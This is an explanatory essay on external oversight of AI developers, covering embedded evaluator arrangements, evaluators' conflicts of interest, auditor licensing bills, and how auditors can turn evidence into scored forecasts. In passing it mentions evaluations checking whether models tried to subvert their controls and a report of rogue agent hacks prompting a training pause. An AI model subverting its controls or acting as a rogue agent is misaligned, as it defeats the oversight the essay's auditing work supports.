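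The critics have made more specific objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Mowshowitz adds that no assessor has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

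OpenAI says that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls only for an independent outside check of a company's controls, so the November agreements may well satisfy it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's much more demanding promise.

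OpenAI has practical reasons to start small. It has to protect its secrets from four organisations at once, and a six-week pilot may expose problems with the arrangement before the company commits to something larger. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, which would make the November terms look more like a first step than a retreat.

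But OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise by December 2026. In September, a forecaster could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was very likely to admit some embedded evaluators that year, but much less likely to give them the access of an employee. The promise was easy to make because it had no deadline and didn't define "employee-like". Anthropic's version was also vague, but about a month later the company announced access close to what it had described.

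Apollo's position shows how little power evaluators have in these negotiations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued on 29 September that meaningful tests require the same access as an employee. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted considerably less for a pilot. The pilot did follow Apollo's earlier proposal, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. It is organised around four of them, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

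If Apollo had refused, OpenAI could have chosen a less demanding evaluator, and outsiders would have learned less. So each evaluator can reasonably accept weak terms, even if they would all get better ones by refusing together. A shared minimum standard could help. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has published one, AEF-1, which covers access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

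### Evaluators with something to sell

Anthropic says an outside evaluator should be economically and operationally independent of the company it evaluates, according to Infobae. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes testing Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities and checking whether they behave as intended.

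Accenture also makes money from those models. In December 2025, it formed a business group with Anthropic to help large companies use Claude, and said that about 30,000 of its staff would receive training. A damning report from Faculty about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Faculty's testers may be honest, but outsiders should give more weight to Faculty's criticism than to its praise, because its parent company gains from the praise.

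Goodfire may have a conflict of interest too. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to a developer has some reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

Nonprofit evaluators can avoid these ties if they have other funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. METR has long refused payment from developers for its evaluations. It secured funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to turn down a developer's contract.

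Even so, a developer can reward an unpaid evaluator with access. METR's influence depends heavily on seeing things that other evaluators can't, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement. The wish to keep companies cooperating had already affected METR's report on OpenAI. A common fund would solve the problem of money, but someone other than the developer would also have to control access.

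Developers can also reward evaluators' staff with jobs. These staff have the skills that developers want, and developers pay much more than nonprofits. American law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from working for a bank they recently examined. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### Proposals to license auditors

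Legislators have proposed several ways to take some of these decisions away from developers. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI models. The state attorney general would have approved each organisation for three years at a time and could have withdrawn approval if, for example, the organisation lost its independence from the AI industry. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that obtained it would have gained a legal defence in later lawsuits over injury or property damage.

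The attorney general would therefore have controlled certifiers' licences, while each developer chose its own certifier. This would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient one, as Countrywide did with its supervisor. The legal defence would have strengthened that incentive, since a certificate from a careless certifier would have protected a developer as well as one from a strict certifier, at least until the attorney general noticed the carelessness.

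A second California bill from 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Companies would still have chosen and paid their auditors. A register like this would help a forecaster see which auditors had attracted complaints, but it wouldn't change an auditor's incentive to please its client.

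Gujarat's experience shows that licensing alone can achieve little. Under the old system, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification if they filed false reports. They still filed many false readings. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it considered them so unreliable, so the threat of losing certification had little effect.

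The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would replace private appointment with an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. But the department would need to hire people with rare skills, and a government can have its own reasons to favour or punish a company. After the surprise restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer might reasonably fear that an official review would be political.

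Anthropic has suggested a lighter approach. According to The Next Web, the company had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the draft in October 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without a licence, an evaluator that missed obvious problems would risk only its reputation, and some developers might prefer an evaluator known for missing them.

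The proposals cover who may become an auditor in more detail than how an audit relationship ends, even though the threat of dismissal makes an auditor cautious. Financial regulation offers an inexpensive remedy. Since 2002, American law has made an independent committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and dismissing the financial auditor. If the auditor leaves, the company has to announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them. The auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

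Anthropic already has to follow these rules for the accountants who check its revenue, but not for safety evaluators such as METR. If the rules covered both, a developer could still dismiss a troublesome evaluator, but forecasters would know within a week and could ask what the evaluator had been about to report.

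## How can an auditor turn evidence into a forecast?

A forecaster who learned that a developer had dismissed its evaluator would have reason to worry, but would still have to work out how likely the company was to do something specific. Getting from evidence to a probability takes roughly seven steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and an outcome that anyone can check.
2. Find similar past cases (a reference class) and use the share in which the event happened as a starting probability.
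3. List the developer's options and what it would gain or lose from each.
4. Decide in advance which signs would make the event more or less likely.
5. Change the probability as those signs appear or fail to appear.
6. Write down every probability with its date.
7. Score the forecast after the deadline.

### Writing the question

The wording of a question can decide whether a forecast is right. Metaculus' *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024) asked users of a forecasting website whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets the terms of a betting market that pays out if one of those companies or xAI pauses work on even a single model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons.

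OpenAI's pause in August 2026 seems to meet Kalshi's terms. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued, so people could argue about whether the pause meets the Metaculus wording. But it came more than seven months after the Metaculus deadline, so forecasters who gave that question a low probability were right, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training the following summer.

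A forecasting question about a developer's promise should name the version of the policy it refers to. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and a question that refers only to "Anthropic's policy" could change meaning when the policy is next revised.

Suppose a developer promises to keep its next model away from most staff until an outside tester approves a system for detecting and stopping misbehaving agents. An auditor could ask, "Before 1 April 2027, will the company let more than 100 employees use the model without the tester's approval of that system?" The auditor could then check the answer against the company's access records.

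### Choosing a starting probability

An auditor can start from how often developers broke similar promises in the past, but the starting probability depends heavily on which promises the auditor counts. Suppose the auditor finds 20 cases in which a developer promised a specific safeguard before staff got a model, and in two of them staff got the model first. The starting probability that staff will get the next model before its promised safeguard is then 10%. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House, so an auditor who counted all those promises might start near 50%. Many of those promises had no deadline, so they are a poor comparison for a safeguard due before staff get the model.

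The company could wait, give the model to a small team, give it to everyone or rewrite the promise. Because a rewrite is easy to overlook, the question refers to the original safeguard. The answer is still Yes if 101 employees get the model early under a new policy. The auditor might start above 10% if a competitor had just released a much better model, or below 10% if the company had just had an embarrassing security incident.

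### Updating the probability

In January, the company promises a large customer a product that its engineers could finish on time only with the new model's help. The auditor had already listed such a promise as a warning sign. The auditor estimates that the company would make one in 80% of cases where it was going to deploy the model early and 20% of cases where it wasn't, which makes the promise four times as likely if early deployment is coming.

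If the company were preparing to deploy early, an evaluator working inside it would notice 60% of the time. The evaluator never raises a false alarm, and by February it has reported nothing. A spokesperson then assures the public that the company will keep its promise. The table starts with 1,000 imaginary companies in this position, and each new piece of evidence rules out those that don't fit it.

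| Evidence | Companies that will deploy early | Companies that won't | Probability of early deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None yet** | 100 | 900 | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| **Promise to the customer** | 80% of 100 = 80 | 20% of 900 = 180 | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% |
| **Evaluator's silence** | 40% of 80 = 32 | 100% of 180 = 180 | 32 ÷ 212 = 15% |
| **Public assurance** | 90% of 32 = 28.8 | 95% of 180 = 171 | 28.8 ÷ 199.8 = 14% |

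The assurance barely changes the probability because companies lose nothing by giving it, so nearly all of them would give it whatever they intended to do. A refusal would be more informative. Only 5% of the companies that planned to wait would refuse, compared with 10% of the others, so a refusal would raise the probability from 15% to 26%.

The evaluator's silence is useful evidence only if the evaluator is free to report what it notices. If its contract stopped it from reporting half of what it noticed, its silence would lower the probability from 31% to 24% instead of 15%. The forecast also depends on the auditor's other estimates. If the promise to the customer were only twice as likely before an early deployment as otherwise, the probability after the evaluator's silence would be 8%. An auditor should try several plausible values before relying on the forecast.

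Each piece of evidence also has to be new. The auditor would learn nothing more from a newspaper article about the customer's contract, so counting it separately would make the probability too high.

### Competing explanations and warning indicators

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, and many learn Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a grid whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

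A developer that moves 30 people off safety testing might be about to skip the tests, might have finished them, or might be reorganising its teams. The move fits all three explanations, so it can't help an auditor choose between them. A long list of unresolved test failures would make it less likely that the developer had finished testing.

Experiments with ACH have been discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had recently trained in ACH with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent and slightly less accurate. But adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

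*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 50 analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or not. Analysts assigned to ACH often skipped steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed. The paper also notes that ACH can give a different answer from probability theory when some explanations start out much more likely than others. In the example above, an auditor who only filled in a grid could forget that early deployment began at 10%. The grid is a reasonable way to avoid fixing on one explanation, but the auditor should calculate the probability separately.

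Analysts also draw up lists of warning indicators, events they would expect to see if an adversary were preparing a particular move. They write the lists beforehand so they can't decide later that whatever happened was significant. The best indicators are things the adversary would have little reason to do otherwise. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Tanks near the border could have been there for an exercise, but an army needs much less blood for an exercise than for an invasion.

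Auditors also need to see an indicator in time to use it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026. The move could have suggested that the company was worried enough about security to delay a model, but Anthropic disclosed it only when announcing that it had already paused some training. An evaluator inside the company could have used the information months earlier.

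### How well do forecasting teams perform?

The best evidence on how to forecast well comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about world events between a month and a year away. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders.

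Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute more accurate forecasts to training, incentives to think rigorously in teams and prediction markets, grouping the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining their answers. Training alone gave a modest benefit. Welton Chang and colleagues found that a module of about an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. AI Impacts ranks past accuracy in the same field as the best sign of a good forecaster, followed by how often someone updates a forecast and how long they spend on it.

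Subject experts don't necessarily forecast better than skilled generalists. In 2022, 169 people from both groups made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. An auditor could therefore put experts on AI companies and proven forecasters on the same team, ask each person for a probability before they talk, and average the results. AI could help the team update its forecasts more often, although *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' comparisons, still ranks professional forecasters above bots.

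The tournament's questions were easier to learn from than an auditor's would be. Its organisers asked hundreds of them and chose ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. An auditor may get only a few questions about a particular company each year, and some of the most important will concern events with a probability of 2%.

### Scoring forecasts about AI companies

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each question, they subtract the forecast from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. They then average the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

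Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people that included questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models' ability to act autonomously. All three happened, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3, or about 0.26. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

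Epoch AI thinks that they may have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to under-report risks, but that their bigger mistake was underestimating how much models could help people make biological weapons. Auditors can better predict which risks a company will disclose if they know which ones it will find.

A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI replaced the whole framework in April 2025, in the middle of the forecast period. A good question includes a rule for what happens if the company changes its categories.

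Forecasts about AI in general have been somewhat better. Metaculus defended a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

Early forecasts about pauses look accurate because the questions were easy. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three. On the later question about pausing all large training runs before 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 2.5% at one point and 0.1% by October 2025. Anyone who assumed that companies never pause would have scored almost perfectly until August 2026.

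Questions whose answers differ between companies are a better test. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (2023), the same two users asked about the three companies' boards, and only OpenAI had created such a committee by the end of 2024.

Kalshi's market did much worse than the Metaculus forecasts. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13% chance of a pause before 2027. OpenAI announced one about two months later, and Anthropic followed two weeks after that. If Yes is the correct answer, a forecast of 13% scores 0.76. But the market had very little trading, with about $5,000 in total and $4 on one day, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* says even $8,000 is too little for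 a credible price. It gives the example of a Kalshi market that put the chance of a surge in German COVID cases at 3% a week before the Omicron variant caused one.

Another market depended on a company's reasons as well as its actions. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, people bet play money on whether the security promises in Anthropic's 2023 policy would make it pause for at least a month. The price was 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. By April 2026, after Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, the price was close to zero, according to Mowshowitz. Later that year, Anthropic delayed pretraining a model by more than a month over security concerns. Traders were right to doubt the promise, but anyone who read the price as the chance of a long security delay would have been badly wrong.

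Another problem with real-money markets is that insiders can profit from them. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 newly opened accounts that bet $309,486 on the launch date of ChatGPT's browser in the 40 hours before the announcement. A sudden burst of bets can therefore be a real signal, but this one would have left an auditor less than two days to act. Insiders could also change the outcome to win a bet. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports that an American regulator has restricted markets on what people will say in speeches, partly because the outcome depends on one person's conduct. A market on a chief executive's next decision has the same weakness.

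Forecasters who don't write anything down can't be scored. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post searched for an earlier statement of this view and found none. Yudkowsky may well have believed it all along, but a dated probability would have been much better evidence of his foresight.

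### Few cases, new leaders and forecasts that change the outcome

An auditor can learn little about a company or a forecaster from a handful of outcomes. A developer that breaks 20% of its promises still has a 33% chance of keeping five in a row. One outcome can also greatly change a forecaster's score when the record is short. If OpenAI had not raised its rating for biological and related risks, the survey's Brier score would have been 0.12 instead of 0.26. Auditors could learn faster by asking many small questions, such as whether a report will appear on time, but skill at forecasting these may not carry over to rare and important decisions.

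An auditor could give decisions made before a change of chief executive half the weight of later ones, then check whether that improves the forecasts. But if a company cheats at random, as in the inspection game, the auditor could not predict when it would cheat next, even with more evidence.

A published forecast can also change the decision it predicts. Suppose an auditor gives a 60% chance of early deployment in each of ten cases, and six of the companies would have gone ahead if the forecasts had not been published. Publishing them might prevent three of those six early deployments, but the auditor's Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.30. A forecast can also encourage early deployment if a company reads that its competitors are unlikely to slow down and decides to speed up.

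The auditor could avoid this by giving a sealed forecast to a regulator and publishing it after the deadline. That makes the score fairer, but the auditor loses the chance to prevent harm. If the danger is serious, the auditor should warn people and accept the worse score.

### Which indicators are worth watching?

Some signs arrive too late to help. For example, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, around the time Anthropic released the model. Someone who knew when METR started testing would have had more warning. The lead times in the table are rough estimates that assume the forecaster can see each sign as soon as it appears.

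| Indicator | What it helps predict | Lead time | How easily a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New data centres** | Larger training runs | One to three years | Very hard, because the buildings are expensive and visible |
| **Contracts for computing power** | The size and timing of training runs | Months to years | Hard, if the company reports them to investors |
| **Staff moving to or from safety work** | A delay or a faster launch | Weeks to months | Possible, but it disrupts other projects |
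| **An evaluator starting pre-release tests** | A release | Days to weeks | Hard to fake, but the company can cancel the release |
| **A model getting access to more company systems** | Wider internal use | Days to weeks | Hard, if an evaluator can check the original records |
| **A looser safety framework** | A decision that the old rules would have delayed | Sometimes none | Hard to fake, but the company chooses when to publish it |
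| **A burst of bets on a launch date** | A product launch | Less than two days | Easy, for anyone willing to risk the money |
| **A public assurance** | Very little | Varies | Very easy |
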